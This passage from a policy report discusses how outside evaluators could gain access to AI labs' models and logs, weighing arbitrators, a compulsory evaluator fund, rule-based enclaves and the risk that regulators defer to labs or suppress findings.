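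If a lab offered totals instead of its agents' logs, as in the sample refusal log, the arbitrator would decide whether the totals were enough to answer the question. If they weren't, the lab would have to hand over the logs under secure conditions. If the lab still withheld them, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so the lab would not pass by refusing.

The arbitrator would need technical help to judge such substitutes. Goyal and colleagues tested how well extra queries or computing power can make up for less access to a model's internal workings. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for measuring how differently a small model treated two groups of people. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. An arbitrator could reasonably accept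 extra queries as a substitute in the first case but not in the second, though the experiments used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose.

Companies would pay for this system through a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose its own evaluator. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, the result and the limitations.

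| System | Who asks the questions | Who settles a dispute over access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | A regulator, subject to appeal | The results, and an overview of each request |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts | The Commission, subject to the courts | No guaranteed publication |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Not settled by the deadlines | Not settled by the deadlines |
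| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | An evaluator the fund assigns | An arbitrator | A statement of scope, result and limitations |

Most of the bodies in this proposal don't exist yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official recognition as verifiers, but no developer has to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed by licensed organisations every six months.

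### Could fixed rules replace case-by-case approval?

A lab and an evaluator could also agree on rules for an enclave before the evaluator writes any queries. The enclave might run any code that uses only approved functions, returns less than a kilobyte and adds enough noise to protect individual users. It would send the result to both sides at the same time, so the lab could not see an unwelcome answer early and block it. A neutral panel, like the team at Yale that decides requests for trial data, could handle queries that did not fit the rules.

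Suppose 90 of an evaluator's 100 queries fit the rules and run automatically. The other 10 go to the panel, which refuses 4. The range of possible rates is then 4 percentage points wide, compared with 23 points when the lab refused 23 queries.

The lab's main opportunity for selection would come earlier, when the two sides wrote the rules. A lab that knew its model was weak on cyberattacks might propose banning all cyberattack tests, citing safety. Rules about a query's form, such as the size of its output, are harder to exploit this way than rules about its subject, so the panel should have to approve any ban on a subject.

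Fixed rules also suit some queries much better than others. A computer can check the size of an output, but no simple rule can determine whether an evaluator should interview an engineer or read a board paper. The lab would still run the computers, as Google did in the double-blind trial, so the contract would need a penalty for switching off the enclave.

### What if the new decider is no better?

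An outside decider doesn't have to be very good to improve on the lab. Suppose the lab objects to the same 23 queries as before, 15 of which would reveal a problem, and a regulator upholds about a third of the objections without knowing what the queries would find. The regulator blocks 5 revealing queries and 3 harmless ones. Of the other 92 queries, 15 reveal a problem, a rate of 16.3%. This is still below the true rate of 20%, because the lab chose where to object, but it is much closer than the 6.5% found when the lab's own decision was final.

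That improvement disappears if the regulator does whatever the lab wants. Kalkar and colleagues warn that few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, and that many of them share professional and social circles with the labs' staff. A regulator would probably recruit from the same group, but without experts it would have to take the lab's word that a test was dangerous. Regulators can at least require staff with conflicts of interest to stand aside, and bring in experts from related fields such as computer security.

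A regulator may also have other priorities. Hurel and colleagues note that the US government's AI testing centre received a new mandate in 2025 focused on national security, including weaknesses in rival countries' AI systems. An agency with that focus might give low priority to an evaluator's request to test how a chatbot affects teenagers, even if it had the power to order the test.

Governments can also suppress findings, as Australian public health academics have reported. A government that uses a lab's model in its armed forces or welfare offices may be as reluctant as the lab to have the model's faults published. If it also controls access to every lab, an evaluator can't avoid it by switching to a competitor. Courts can help, and so can a rule that the body deciding on access has no say over publication.

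The regulator's own refusals should therefore be public too. The EU's rules don't require this. A regulator must publish an overview only of the requests it sends to a platform. If it rejects a researcher's application, it must give the researcher its reasons, but it doesn't have to tell anyone else that the application existed.
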